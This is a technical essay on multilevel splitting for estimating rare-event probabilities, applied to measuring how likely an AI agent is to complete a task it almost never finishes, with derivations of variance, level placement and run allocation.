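# Importance functions and threshold placement in multilevel splitting, applied to AI agents' progress on tasks

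## Estimating a small success probability in stages

Multilevel splitting is a simulation method for estimating the probability of an event so rare that ordinary repetition seldom produces it. The simulation saves the runs that get part of the way to the event, starts copies from those points, saves the copies that get further, and repeats this until some reach the event. Multiplying the success rates of the stages estimates the event's probability. Physicists use the method to estimate how much radiation gets through a shield. L'Ecuyer, Demers and Tuffin (2006), in *Splitting for Rare-Event Simulation*, also list data losses in telecommunication networks and the risk that two aircraft come too close as applications.

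The idea goes back to a 1951 paper by Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris on particles passing through a barrier. Their simulation splits a particle into two, each with half the weight, "whenever a particle passes from a less important to a more important region" (quoted by Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues in *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities*). Kahn and Harris credited the idea to John von Neumann, according to *Unbiased Simulation of Rare Events in Continuous Time* (Hodgson, Johansen and Pollock, 2021), and *Multistability and rare spontaneous transitions in barotropic β-plane turbulence* (2020) traces it to his unpublished work on the Manhattan Project. People have reinvented it several times since, for packet losses in networks (under the name RESTART) and for polymer chains.

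The same estimation problem comes up with AI agents, which are language models with software that lets them run commands, write files or browse the web over many steps. An evaluator may want to know how likely an agent is to finish a task that it almost never finishes, because even a low probability of success may be unacceptable if the task is dangerous (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024, *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*).

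### Why plain repetition fails

Call the success probability γ. It is the chance that one complete run from the start ends in success. The obvious way to estimate it is to run the agent n times and divide the number of successes by n. The variance of that estimate is γ(1 − γ)/n, which looks reassuringly small when γ is small. But an error of 0.001 is harmless if γ is a half and ruinous if γ is 1/10,000, so the useful measure is the relative variance, the variance divided by γ²:

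relative variance = (1 − γ)/(γn) ≈ 1/(γn)

The relative error of the estimate is the square root of its relative variance, about 1/√(γn), where γ is the success probability and n is the number of runs. For γ = 1/10,000, a relative error of 10% requires 1/(γn) = 0.01, so n = 1,000,000. At $1 per run, the estimate would cost $1 million.

In a made-up task with three stages, an agent has to submit the contents of a protected file on a practice server. Normally it logs in as an ordinary user, then gains administrator rights, then finds the file and submits its contents. Suppose that 1 run in 20 gets a login, 1 in 20 of those gains administrator rights, and 1 in 25 of those submits the right contents. Then γ = 1/20 × 1/20 × 1/25 = 1/10,000, though the evaluator knows none of these numbers.

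With 3,000 complete runs, the evaluator would have about a 74% chance of seeing no successes and reporting zero. A single success would make the estimate 1/3,000, more than three times too high. Most of the effort in those runs goes into the login. Only about 150 runs get past it, and seven or eight gain administrator rights, so the evaluator learns a lot about the first stage and almost nothing about the last.

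### The product identity

Splitting measures a run's progress with an importance function h, which assigns a number to each state. A state is everything needed to restart a run from a given point: the agent's context and memory, the files and the environment. In the example, h could be 0 at the start, 1 after the login, 2 with administrator rights and 3 after a correct submission. The levels, or thresholds, are increasing values of h, ℓ₁ < ℓ₂ < … < ℓₘ, and a run succeeds when it reaches ℓₘ.

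Let Dₖ be the event that a run, at some time before it ends, reaches a state with h at or above ℓₖ. A run that has reached a high level has also reached every lower one, so each event contains the next. The definition of conditional probability then gives

γ = P(Dₘ) = P(D₁) × P(D₂ | D₁) × … × P(Dₘ | Dₘ₋₁) = p₁ p₂ … pₘ

where pₖ is the chance that a run which has reached level k − 1 goes on to reach level k.

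This is exact even if the stages are dependent or a run skips steps. If the agent finds a backup copy of the file that any user can read and submits the contents without becoming administrator, its score jumps from 1 to 3, and it reaches levels 2 and 3 at the same moment. An agent that gains administrator rights and then locks itself out has still reached level 2. The only requirement on h is that a state is at or above the top level exactly when it is successful.

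The identity also applies to problems that don't involve a run. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies it to a random vector with a score, where the rare event is a score above some threshold. Copies of a vector would stay identical, so the algorithm moves each copy by a random step that keeps its score above the current level. Copies of an agent's unfinished run become different as each one continues.

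### The algorithm

In its most common form, with n runs at every stage, splitting goes as follows.

1. Start n runs from the beginning. Stop each one when it first reaches level 1, or when it ends in failure. Save the complete state of every run that reaches the level. These are the entrance states of level 1, and R₁ is their number.
2. Start n new runs from the saved states, drawing a state at random for each run, with replacement. Give each copy fresh randomness, so that two copies of one state can go different ways. Save the entrance states of level 2 and count them as R₂.
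3. Do the same for each further level. At the last one, Rₘ is the number of successes. If no run reaches some level, stop and report zero.
4. Multiply the success rates: the estimate of γ is (R₁/n) × (R₂/n) × … × (Rₘ/n).

Suppose the evaluator runs the server task with n = 1,000, and 48 of the first 1,000 runs log in. The evaluator saves those 48 sessions and starts 1,000 new runs from them, about 21 from each. Of these new runs, 55 gain administrator rights. The evaluator saves those 55 sessions and starts another 1,000 runs from them, and 37 submit the right contents. The estimated success probability is 0.048 × 0.055 × 0.037, or about 0.98 in 10,000.

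So 3,000 partial runs have produced 37 successes, where 3,000 complete runs would produce 0.3 on average. The 37 successes are not independent, because they all descend from 55 administrator sessions, which in turn descend from at most 48 logins. If those logins happened to be unusually good or bad, that affects every later number.

### Fixed effort and fixed splitting

The procedure above uses the fixed-effort design, in which the number of runs per stage stays the same however many states the evaluator has saved. The alternative is fixed splitting, in which each saved state gets the same number of copies. Garvels and Kroese (1998) named both designs in *A Comparison of RESTART Implementations*.

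Suppose each saved state in the server task gets 20 copies. Then 48 logins lead to 960 runs. If 53 of those gain administrator rights, the last stage has 1,060 runs, of which perhaps 39 succeed. In the product of the success rates the intermediate counts cancel, and what remains is the number of successes divided by the largest number that could have occurred:

39/(1,000 × 20 × 20) = 39/400,000 ≈ 0.98 in 10,000

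With fixed splitting, the number of runs can grow too large or fall to almost none. Twenty copies is right here because 1 in 20 gets through, so on average one copy of each state reaches the next level. Glasserman and colleagues derive the same rule for their models. With 30 copies, the number of runs would grow by half at every such stage, and 1,000 runs would become more than three million after twenty stages. With 10 copies, the number would halve at every stage, and about one run would be left after ten stages. Setting the number of copies well requires knowing the pₖ, which the evaluator is trying to estimate.

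Garvels and Kroese concluded that fixed effort generally does better than fixed splitting. L'Ecuyer and colleagues add that fixed splitting is better in the limit of very rare events if the splitting factors are ideal, but its efficiency is so sensitive to those factors that they too usually prefer fixed effort in practice. Fixed effort needs more storage, because the number of copies to make of each saved state isn't known until the stage is over, so all the entrance states of a level have to stay on disk together. Fixed splitting can follow one run and all its descendants to the end before starting the next, so it needs at most one saved state per level. This difference could decide which method to use for an agent whose state includes a disk image.

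Within fixed effort, the evaluator can also reduce the variance slightly, without extra runs, by sharing the runs as evenly as possible among the saved states instead of drawing starting states at random. Garvels and Kroese worked out the effect for two stages. Let V be the variance, across entrance states, of the chance of reaching the next level. With 50 saved states and 1,000 runs, the variance of the second success rate includes a term equal to 0.019V under even sharing and 0.01998V under random drawing, so even sharing reduces that term by about 5%.

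### Why the estimate is right on average

An estimator is unbiased if its average over many repetitions of the whole experiment equals the true value. The splitting estimate is unbiased for any importance function and any levels that the evaluator chooses before the simulation starts. Its unbiasedness needs a proof because the stages depend on one another.

Write q(x) for the success probability from state x, the chance that a run in state x goes on to succeed. Physicists and chemists call q the committor function. Nobody has to know q to use the method; it appears only in the argument. After stage k, define

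Mₖ = (R₁/n) × … × (Rₖ/n) × (average of q over the entrance states of level k)

and let Mₖ be zero if no run got that far. At the outset M₀ is q at the starting state, which is γ. At the end every saved state is a success, so q is 1 for all of them and Mₘ is the splitting estimate itself. It is enough to show that each stage leaves the expected value of M unchanged.

The last two factors of Mₖ are Rₖ/n and the average of q over the Rₖ entrance states. Their product is the sum of q over those states, divided by n. This is an average over the n runs of stage k, in which a run contributes q(its entrance state) if it reached level k and 0 if it did not. To succeed, a run that starts from a saved state x must first reach level k and then succeed from the state where it entered, so its expected contribution is q(x). The starting states are drawn at random from the entrance states of level k − 1,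 so the expected average over the stage is the average of q over those entrance states. Multiplying this by the earlier success rates, which are already fixed, gives Mₖ₋₁. By induction, the expected value of Mₘ is M₀ = γ.

The same induction works for fixed splitting, with sums in place of averages. Making c copies of each state multiplies the expected sum of q by c, and the estimator divides by c to cancel this factor. *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (2016) gives a version of the induction that tracks the expected number of runs in each entrance state.

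The product of the stage success rates is an unbiased estimate of the overall success probability, but only because dependences between the stages balance out over all possible experiments. Hodgson and colleagues credit the rigorous proof to Amrein and Künsch (2011), who also found and repaired a problem in an earlier argument by Garvels (2000). L'Ecuyer and colleagues give a shorter argument, which assumes that the success rate of stage k averages to pₖ whatever the counts from the earlier stages. That assumption can fail from the third stage on. For example, a high count of administrator sessions is a sign that the saved logins were good. If good logins also lead to better administrator sessions, the third success rate will average above p₃ when that count is high.

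The proof doesn't depend on what h measures, but it relies on several assumptions, each of which can fail for agents.

The saved state has to be complete, because the step "its expected contribution is exactly q(x)" relies on a restarted copy having the same prospects as the original run had at that moment. Suppose the practice server locks an account after ten wrong passwords, and the original run had used up nine. A snapshot of only the agent's machine omits that counter, so the copies can make more wrong guesses than the original run could. The saved state must also include the remaining token or time budget.

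The restarts also have to begin from states the agent reached, with each saved state equally likely to be chosen. If the evaluator writes a tidy login session by hand and starts the second stage there, the stage measures the chance of continuing from that session, which need not equal the average chance over the logins the agent actually produces. Discarding the messier saved sessions causes the same problem.

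Zeros count as well. An evaluator who discards an experiment because nobody reached level 2, and tries again, will overestimate γ.

Theory can relax only one condition, that the levels be fixed in advance. Adaptive multilevel splitting sets the levels during the simulation, from the scores that the runs have reached. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015), in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, proved that a suitable implementation remains unbiased for every importance function and every number of runs. This result depends heavily on how the algorithm treats runs with tied scores, and ties occur constantly when an agent's score has only four possible values.

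### Comparing designs on an equal budget

An unbiased estimator can still produce single estimates that are far off. The relative variance measures how far off they are likely to be, but using it alone favours designs that need more computation, since more copies nearly always reduce it. Researchers therefore usually compare designs by their work-normalised variance, which is the variance multiplied by the expected amount of computation. Glasserman and colleagues point out that this amounts to comparing the designs' variances for the same total computation. If one experiment has variance v and uses w units of computation, C units allow C/w experiments, and their average has variance vw/C. L'Ecuyer and colleagues call the reciprocal of the work-normalised variance efficiency.

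The server task shows the size of the effect under ideal conditions, where all entrance states of a level have the same chance of reaching the next one and the stages are therefore independent. Garvels and Kroese show that the relative variance is then the product of the terms 1 + (1 − pₖ)/(pₖn), minus 1. With 1,000 runs per stage this is 1.019 × 1.019 × 1.024 − 1, or about 0.063, which means a relative error of 25%. Counting every partial run as a complete one, which overstates the work splitting requires, gives a total of 3,000 runs, and the relative variance times the number of runs is about 190. For plain repetition the same product is 9,999, whatever the number of runs. Plain repetition would therefore need about 158,000 complete runs to reach a relative error of 25%, some 53 times as many as splitting.

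Real agents will do worse than this. Entrance states are not all equally good, and saving and restoring them costs something too.

### The milestone method

Agent evaluators already have a technique that closely resembles splitting. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong and colleagues, 2024) introduced the milestone method for tasks that an agent never completed in ordinary runs. A milestone is a named step of the task, such as "has administrator rights", and is usually written down by a person. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Phuong and colleagues set up a starting state for every milestone in advance and gave the agent ten tries from each. They then combined the results, with a uniform prior for each milestone's success rate, into an upper bound on the probability that one complete trial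 succeeds. This bound is the upper end of a one-sided 97.5% Bayesian credible interval.

The method uses the same product identity as splitting. One difference is that the agent starts each milestone from a human-written "golden" solution of the earlier ones, so the stage success rates may differ from the pₖ of the agent's own runs. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state the corresponding assumption for their certificates, that success rates from prepared states must be upper bounds on those from the states the agent reaches in deployment. They note that the evaluation does not test this assumption. Højmark and colleagues describe a variant that draws the starting states from the agent's own successful runs at the previous milestone. This variant is fixed-effort splitting with milestones as levels, as long as the order of the milestones causes no problems.

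The milestone method also differs from splitting in assuming that the agent can complete the task only by passing every milestone in the listed order. The agent that read the backup copy succeeded without passing "has administrator rights", so the product excludes its success and gives only the probability of succeeding by the planned route. Splitting with the function h from above would have counted that success. Experiments are needed to determine how much these differences matter for real agents.

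### What remains to choose

An evaluator could use the number of files on the agent's disk as the importance function, put success at the top, and still get the right answer on average, but most single estimates might be useless. The accuracy of a single estimate therefore depends on two choices that the proof leaves open. The first is the importance function, which determines which runs count as further along and so which ones the simulation copies. Garvels, van Ommeren and Kroese, in *On the importance function in splitting simulation*, show that the natural choice is usually not the best when a state has more than one dimension, and that the best function ranks states by q(x), which nobody knows. The second is which values of the function to use as levels, where the simplest theory favours stages of equal difficulty.

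## Why the stages should be equally hard, and how many there should be

The simplest theory of level placement uses the same idealized assumptions we made above for the server task, that entrance states are equally good and stages are independent. The relative variance then depends only on the conditional probabilities pₖ and the number of runs, so we can work out the best levels exactly.

### The variance of independent stages

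With n runs in stage k, the success rate Rₖ/n has mean pₖ and variance pₖ(1 − pₖ)/n. Its mean square is therefore pₖ² + pₖ(1 − pₖ)/n. For independent stages, the mean square of the product of the success rates is the product of their mean squares. Dividing by γ² and subtracting 1 gives the formula that produced 0.063 for the server task:

relative variance = (1 + (1 − p₁)/(np₁)) × … × (1 + (1 − pₘ)/(npₘ)) − 1

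For large n the terms with n² and higher powers in the denominator are negligible, which leaves

relative variance ≈ (1/n) × [(1 − p₁)/p₁ + … + (1 − pₘ)/pₘ]

Each stage contributes the odds against passing it, divided by the number of runs per stage. In the server task the odds are 19, 19 and 24, so 1,000 runs per stage give 62/1,000 = 0.062, very close to the exact value.

For equal stages, L'Ecuyer and colleagues state that the approximation is good when n is much larger than (m − 1)(1 − p)/p. Their example has γ = 10⁻²⁰, twenty stages with p = 1/10, and 1,000 runs per stage. The sum gives a relative variance of 20 × 9/1,000 = 0.18, which is a relative error of 42%. The exact relative variance is 0.196. With 1,000 complete runs and no splitting, it would be 10¹⁷.

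### Equal stages have the smallest variance

Suppose that the number of stages m is given and that the evaluator can put the levels anywhere. The product of the pₖ is always γ, so making one stage easier makes another harder. The approximate variance depends on the sum of the terms (1 − pₖ)/pₖ, which equals the sum of the 1/pₖ minus m. An arithmetic mean is never smaller than the geometric mean of the same numbers, so

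(1/p₁ + … + 1/pₘ)/m ≥ (1/(p₁ × … × pₘ))^(1/m) = γ^(−1/m)

with equality only when all the pₖ are the same. The best choice is therefore pₖ = γ^(1/m) for every stage. For γ = 1/10,000 and two stages, two chances of 1/100 give a sum of 99 + 99 = 198. Chances of 1/10 and 1/1,000 give 9 + 999 = 1,008, because the hard stage loses far more than the easy one gains.

The same holds for the exact formula, even when n is small. Write xₖ = −ln pₖ, so that the xₖ add up to |ln γ|. The logarithm of the product in the exact formula is then the sum of the terms

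f(xₖ) = ln(1 + (e^xₖ − 1)/n)

The second derivative of f is (n − 1)eˣ/(n − 1 + eˣ)², which is positive for n > 1, so f is convex. If the xₖ have a fixed total, the sum of the f(xₖ) is therefore smallest when the xₖ are all equal. With n = 1 the second derivative is zero and the levels make no difference, because an experiment with one run per stage is a single complete run with pauses.

Equally hard stages need not be equally wide on the scale of the importance function. Level k belongs at the score that a complete run reaches with probability γ^(k/m). Garvels and colleagues show that these scores are evenly spaced if the probability of reaching a score falls exponentially as the score rises. This need not hold for an agent. If h is the percentage of a task that an agent has finished, the step from 80% to 90% could be a hundred times harder than the step from 10% to 20%. Milestones written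 in advance may also be impossible to move, which would leave the stages unequal.

### How many levels if every stage costs the same

The number of stages, m, should be chosen to minimise the relative variance multiplied by the total computation, as in the comparison with plain repetition. With equal stages and n runs in each, the relative variance is about m(1 − p)/(pn), which keeps falling as m grows, but each extra stage adds n runs.

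Lagnoux, in *Rare Event Simulation*, derives this product for any cost per run. If a run in a stage costs h(p) on average, the total cost is mnh(p), and

relative variance × cost ≈ m² h(p)(1 − p)/p, where p = γ^(1/m)

(In this formula h stands for a cost, not for the importance function.) In the simplest case every run costs one unit, whichever stage it belongs to. With x = −ln p the number of stages is |ln γ|/x, and the product becomes

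(ln γ)² × (eˣ − 1)/x²

Setting the derivative to zero gives x = 2(1 − e⁻ˣ), whose positive solution is x ≈ 1.594. The best p is therefore about 0.20, and the best number of stages is |ln γ|/1.594, or about 0.63|ln γ|. Rarer events need more stages, but each stage should still have a success rate of about one-fifth. For γ = 1/10,000, the formula gives 5.8 stages, or six in practice. In Lagnoux's example, γ is 10⁻¹² and the budget is 1,000 runs. The best design then has seventeen stages with 59 runs in each.

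At the optimum the product is about 1.54(ln γ)², which grows very slowly as γ falls. It rises from 131 at γ = 10⁻⁴ to 524 at γ = 10⁻⁸, while with plain repetition it rises from about 10,000 to 100 million.

Garvels and Kroese get a different rule from the same variance formula. They replace (1 − p)/p by 1/p, which is reasonable if p is small, and minimise m²/p instead. The minimum is at x = 2, so p = e⁻² ≈ 0.135 and m = |ln γ|/2. The approximation isn't very accurate at that value of p, but in the full formula p = e⁻² gives 1.60(ln γ)², only about 3% more than the minimum.

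*Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* gives a rule that shows how flat the minimum is. Under the same costs, adding a level inside a stage does not help if that stage's success rate is 1/9 or more. At exactly 1/9, one stage gives 1 × 8 = 8, and two stages with p = 1/3 each give 4 × 2 = 8. So an evaluator with two neighbouring stages with 50% success rates should merge them, at least if a run in either costs as much as a run in the merged stage.

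### The one-half rule for RESTART

Other advice puts the levels much closer together. RESTART is a form of splitting that ends most copies when they fall back below the level where they began, so it spends little time on failures. Garvels and Kroese note that a 1994 analysis of RESTART also gave e⁻². According to L'Ecuyer and colleagues, the researchers behind that analysis did a more careful one in 2002, found that the pₖ should be as small as possible, and recommended p = 1/2 with two copies.

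That description seems to contain a slip, since 1/2 would be an odd recommendation if small values were best. Villén-Altamirano and Villén-Altamirano (2011), in their tutorial on the method they developed, *The Rare Event Simulation Method RESTART*, conclude the opposite, that p should be as close to 1 as possible, with the levels as close together as possible. The number of copies should be about 1/p, and it has to be a whole number greater than one, because a level has no effect if a run continues from it as a single copy. The smallest such number is two, which corresponds to p = 1/2.

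They also bound the cost of using wider stages. Compared with infinitely many levels, stages with success rate p multiply the required computation by at most

(1 − p)²/(p(ln p)²)

This is 1.04 for p = 0.5, 1.53 for p = 0.1 and 4.62 for p = 0.01. Raising p above 0.5 gains almost nothing, and even p = 0.1 is tolerable. If the importance function has only a few values and the probability of moving from one to the next is below 0.5, they advise putting a level at every value.

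Lagnoux's formula explains the difference between one-fifth and one-half. If a run takes 1/p units of computation, so that harder stages take more, the best p is about 0.52. For γ = 10⁻¹² this means 42 stages instead of 17. If a run takes 1/p − 1 units, more levels always help. Lagnoux derives 1/p − 1 from a random walk that moves up or down one step at a time and stops at the next level or just below its starting point. Such a walk needs very few steps to cross a narrow stage. In general, the best number of levels is finite if every run takes at least some fixed amount of computation, however easy its stage.

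### What the rules mean for an agent restarted from checkpoints

An agent that continues from a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of its complete state, doesn't repeat the work that led there. Charging a full run for every stage therefore overstates the cost. Suppose instead that a complete run takes one unit of computation, that each of the m stages takes 1/m, and that failures end with their stage. Then n runs in every stage cost n units in total, and the product becomes

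m(1 − p)/p

As m grows, this falls steadily towards |ln γ|, which is 9.2 for γ = 1/10,000. Under these costs, more levels always help.

Failing agents often don't stop at the end of a stage, however. An agent that can't gain administrator rights may keep trying until it runs out of time or tokens. Suppose that a successful run uses the whole time limit, with 1/m of it in each stage, and that every failing run also continues to the limit. A run in stage k then costs 1/m if it reaches the next level and (m − k + 1)/m if it doesn't. Adding this up over the stages gives a total cost of n(p + (1 − p)(m + 1)/2), and so a product of

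m(1 − p)/p × (p + (1 − p)(m + 1)/2)

The table gives the relative variance times the cost for γ = 1/10,000 under all three assumptions.

| Stages m | Success rate p | Every stage costs a full run | Every stage costs its share of a run | Failures run to the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 9,999 | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 396 | 198 | 296 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 144 | 36 | 85 |
| 6 | 0.22 | 131 | 22 | 65 |
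| 8 | 0.32 | 138 | 17 | 59 |
| 16 | 0.56 | 199 | 12 | 53 |
| Very many | near 1 | no limit | 9.2 | 52 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few levels, however much work each run takes. Four stages cut the product by a factor of about 70 even when every run takes a full unit of work. Beyond that, the assumptions matter more. Going from six stages to sixteen makes the estimate take 52% more work in the third column, 43% less in the fourth and 18% less in the last.

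The server task's three stages are almost equally hard, so moving its levels would barely help, but it has too few stages. With three equally hard stages, the product is 185 if every run takes a full unit of work, and 62 if each stage takes only its share. Dividing each stage into two equally hard stages would reduce these figures to 131 and 22. This requires an importance function that distinguishes a session halfway to administrator rights from one that has just logged in, which the function with values 0, 1, 2 and 3 can't do.

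Failures take up an even larger share of the total time if successful agents work quickly. Suppose that a successful agent completes each stage in negligible time and that every failure uses the full time limit. A run then takes about 1 − p of the time limit on average, and the product is m²(1 − p)²/p. This falls towards (ln γ)², or 85, as the number of stages grows. It is 130 with four stages, 95 with eight and 87 with sixteen. Divided by (ln γ)², it is the formula that Villén-Altamirano and Villén-Altamirano use as their bound for RESTART, so their advice applies here too. Stages with a success rate of one-half give a product only 4% higher than infinitely many stages would.

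Stopping agents that look stuck saves money but makes the estimate too low, because some of them would have recovered. Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues (1996), in *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation: Analysis of Simple Cases*, calculated the size of this kind of error in a model of a queue, where each additional customer is a level and a run fails when the queue empties. They counted a run as a failure as soon as it had dropped a certain number of levels below its starting point. With twenty levels and arrivals half as frequent as departures, stopping runs after a drop of five levels makes the estimate 19% too low on average, while with a drop of ten levels the error is 0.4%. For agents, the size of the error depends on how often runs that look stuck would recover, which the evaluator can measure by letting a random sample of them continue.

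Saving and restoring states also takes compute. Let s be the compute needed to restore one saved state, as a fraction of a complete run. If each stage otherwise uses only its share of a run's compute, the product becomes m(1 − p)/p × (1 + sm). When restoring a virtual machine and the agent's context takes 1% of a run, the best number of stages for γ = 1/10,000 is about 25, with p ≈ 0.69. At 10%, it is about ten, with p ≈ 0.40. As s grows further, restoring dominates the total compute and the best p moves back to one-fifth. The one-fifth and one-half rules are both reasonable for agents, depending on how much compute a checkpoint takes, and an evaluator who is unsure will lose little by choosing a value in between.

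These calculations assume large n, but agent runs are expensive, and an evaluator may be able to afford only 50 per stage. With six equal stages and γ = 1/10,000, the exact relative variance is then 0.52, compared with the approximate 0.44. This raises the product of relative variance and cost, counting each run as a full run, from 131 to 157. Even with ideal levels, this 300-run experiment would have a relative error of 72%.

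### How many copies of each saved state

With fixed splitting, making about 1/p copies of each saved state keeps the number of runs steady. To prove that this number of copies is also the most efficient, Glasserman and colleagues treat the runs as a branching process, the standard model of a population in which each individual has a random number of offspring. Each saved state is an individual, and its offspring are its copies that reach the next level. With c copies of each state, the average number of offspring is μ = cp.

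The trade-off can be worked out directly when the stages are equal and every run costs one unit. Starting from n runs, stage k has nμ^(k−1) runs on average. The total cost is therefore

n(1 + μ + μ² + … + μ^(m−1))

The relative variance has the same form, except that each stage contributes in inverse proportion to its expected number of runs:

((1 − p)/(pn)) × (1 + 1/μ + 1/μ² + … + 1/μ^(m−1))

The computation required grows exponentially with the number of stages if μ is above 1, and the variance does if μ is below 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of the two sums is at least m², with equality only when μ = 1, which means c = 1/p. Replacing μ with 1/μ leaves the product unchanged, so making twice the optimal number of copies increases it exactly as much as making half.

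With few stages, the exact number of copies matters little. If p = 1/5 and there are six stages, using six copies instead of five takes 10% more computation for the same accuracy, and using four takes 15% more. With twenty stages, six copies take 2.7 times as much computation as five, and four copies take 4.2 times as much.

Glasserman and colleagues saw this sensitivity in experiments on queues. Their program completed 490,000 independent starts, with all their descendants, in about 500 seconds of computing when it made five copies at each level, but only 1,150 when it made eight. In another experiment, the best number of copies was 2.33, which they rounded to 2. Over forty levels, this rounding reduces the expected number of surviving runs by a factor of about 450.

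When 1/p isn't a whole number, they recommend choosing the number of copies at random from the two nearest whole numbers so that it averages 1/p. For p = 0.4, each saved state gets two or three copies with equal probability. This raises the variance in the number of offspring from 0.60 to 0.64, a small increase that is worth accepting to avoid a systematic surplus or deficit of offspring.

Equal stages are usually best under fixed splitting too, but not always. Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues (1996) minimise the product of variance and computation with 1/p copies in each stage, and argue that equal pₖ give the minimum because the product is convex. However, it isn't convex in general. For γ = 1/4, two stages with p = 1/2 give a product of 4, while stages with p = 0.9 and p = 0.28 give 3.87 and a single stage gives 3. When every run takes the same amount of computation, stages with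 p above one-half waste runs, and making the stages unequal reduces the product because it comes closer to removing one. This problem doesn't arise when p is one-fifth.

### Letting the runs set the levels

Placing the levels so that every pₖ is equal requires knowing how hard each part of the task is, which a pilot run can estimate. In his doctoral thesis, Garvels suggested devoting about 10% of the simulation effort to a pilot that sets the levels, and warned that too small a pilot can put them in the wrong places. The main experiment then uses fixed levels and new runs, so its estimate remains unbiased.

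Cérou and Guyader (2007), in *Adaptive Particle Techniques and Rare Event Estimation*, do both jobs in the same experiment. Their algorithm fixes the success rate of each stage and looks for the level that produces it. With 1,000 runs and a success rate of one-fifth, it sets each level so that 200 runs reach it.

1. Let all 1,000 runs continue to their end, and record the highest score that each one reached.
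2. Sort the runs by their highest scores and set the level so that exactly 200 runs exceeded it.
3. Keep those 200 runs. Replace each of the other 800 with a new run that starts from the level, let it continue to its end, and record its highest score.
4. Sort all 1,000 highest scores again and repeat steps 2 and 3 until more than 200 runs have succeeded.
5. Multiply 0.2 by itself once for every level, then multiply by the fraction of runs that succeeded.

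If the experiment sets five levels and then ends with 312 successes, the estimate is 0.2⁵ × 0.312, or about 1 in 10,000.

Cérou and Guyader analyse a one-dimensional process with a continuous path. Every run that crosses a given level does so in the same state, so the level alone determines where a new run starts. An agent can cross a level in many different states, so each new run has to start from the state in which one of the surviving runs first crossed it.

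For large n, they prove that the relative variance is

(1/n) × (J(1 − p)/p + (1 − r)/r)

where J is the number of levels and r is the probability of success from the last of them. For γ = 1/10,000 and p = 0.2 this is 22.2/n. The best possible six fixed levels give 21.8/n, so setting the levels during the simulation costs almost nothing in accuracy. Fixed levels reach their figure only if the evaluator happens to place them perfectly. In a test on a random process with a downward drift, the algorithm estimated a probability of 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ with an error of about 5%, using 20,000 runs at a time.

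The variance falls as p approaches 1 and the algorithm discards fewer runs at each step. Because J is about |ln γ|/|ln p|, and (1 − p)/(p|ln p|) tends to 1, the relative variance tends to |ln γ|/n and the variance to γ²|ln γ|/n. *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm in an idealized setting* (Bréhier, 2015) gives the same limit for fixed levels with equal success rates.

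The extreme case, in which the algorithm discards only the single worst run at each step, has a short proof. Replace every score by −ln of the probability that a complete run exceeds it. If no two runs can tie, the highest scores on this new scale follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, and a run succeeds when it passes |ln γ|. The exponential distribution has no memory, so the runs above any level look like a fresh sample that starts there. The lowest of n such scores is on average 1/n above the current level. The number of discarded runs J before the level passes |ln γ| therefore has a Poisson distribution with mean n|ln γ|. Each discard multiplies the estimate by 1 − 1/n, so

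average of (1 − 1/n)^J = e^(−|ln γ|) = γ

relative variance = γ^(−1/n) − 1 ≈ |ln γ|/n

The estimate is unbiased for every n. Bréhier reports that later work proved the same for any number of discarded runs per step. In 2006, L'Ecuyer and colleagues had described the adaptive estimator as biased. The proofs of unbiasedness assume that ties are impossible and that the algorithm can draw new runs independently from all those that would exceed the level. An agent evaluation can only approximate such draws, by copying the survivors.

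With n = 100 and γ = 1/10,000, discarding one run at a time takes about 921 replacements, or 1,021 runs in all, and gives a relative error of 31%. The same number of complete runs without splitting would give an error of more than 300%. But the replacements have to happen one after another, because each level depends on the result of the previous run. If a run takes an hour, the experiment takes over five weeks. Replacing 80% of the runs at each step needs only about six rounds, and the runs within a round can happen in parallel. The relative variance times the number of runs is about 111 with these large batches, compared with 99 for single replacements, so the large batches are clearly better for agents because they save so much time with little loss of efficiency.

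Adaptive levels can only be as fine as the scores. In the server task, about 950 of the first 1,000 runs end with a score of 0 and about 50 with a score of 1 or more, so no level separates the best 200 from the rest.

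## What unequally hard milestones cost, and how to divide the runs

An evaluator can't always make the stages equally hard, because many tasks have only a few points where anyone can tell that the agent has made progress. The agent's chances of getting from one point to the next may differ by a factor of several hundred, but the evaluator can still decide how many runs to give each stage. Suppose, as before, that all entrance states of a level are equally good.

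### Four milestones and 4,000 runs

Suppose a task has γ = 1/10,000 and four milestones, the last of which is success itself, and we divide 4,000 runs equally among the four stages. If one run in ten passes each stage, the odds against passing a stage are 9 to 1. The relative variance is then about 4 × 9/1,000 = 0.036, a relative error of 19%.

Now suppose that half the runs pass each of the first three milestones, but only 8 in 10,000 pass the last. The success probability is still 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.0008 = 1/10,000. But the odds against passing are now 1, 1, 1 and 1,249, so the relative variance is about 1.25 and the relative error 112%. With 4,000 complete runs and no splitting, the relative variance would be 2.5, so splitting only halves it.

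The estimate from any single experiment is poor. The last stage produces 0.8 successes on average, and in 45% of experiments it produces none, so the estimate is zero. One success gives an estimate of about 1.25 in 10,000 and two give about 2.5 in 10,000, with hardly any estimates in between. The first three stages use three-quarters of the runs but contribute only 0.003 to the relative variance of 1.25.

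### The square-root rule

Write oₖ = (1 − pₖ)/pₖ for the odds against passing stage k, nₖ for the number of runs in that stage and cₖ for the cost of one of them. The relative variance is approximately o₁/n₁ + … + oₘ/nₘ, and the total cost is C = c₁n₁ + … + cₘnₘ. One more unit of money in stage k buys 1/cₖ runs and lowers the variance by about oₖ/(cₖnₖ²). In the best division this reduction is the same for every stage, because otherwise the evaluator could gain by moving money to the stage where it is largest. It follows that nₖ should be proportional to

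√(oₖ/cₖ) = √((1 − pₖ)/(pₖcₖ))

and that the smallest possible relative variance is

(√(o₁c₁) + … + √(oₘcₘ))²/C

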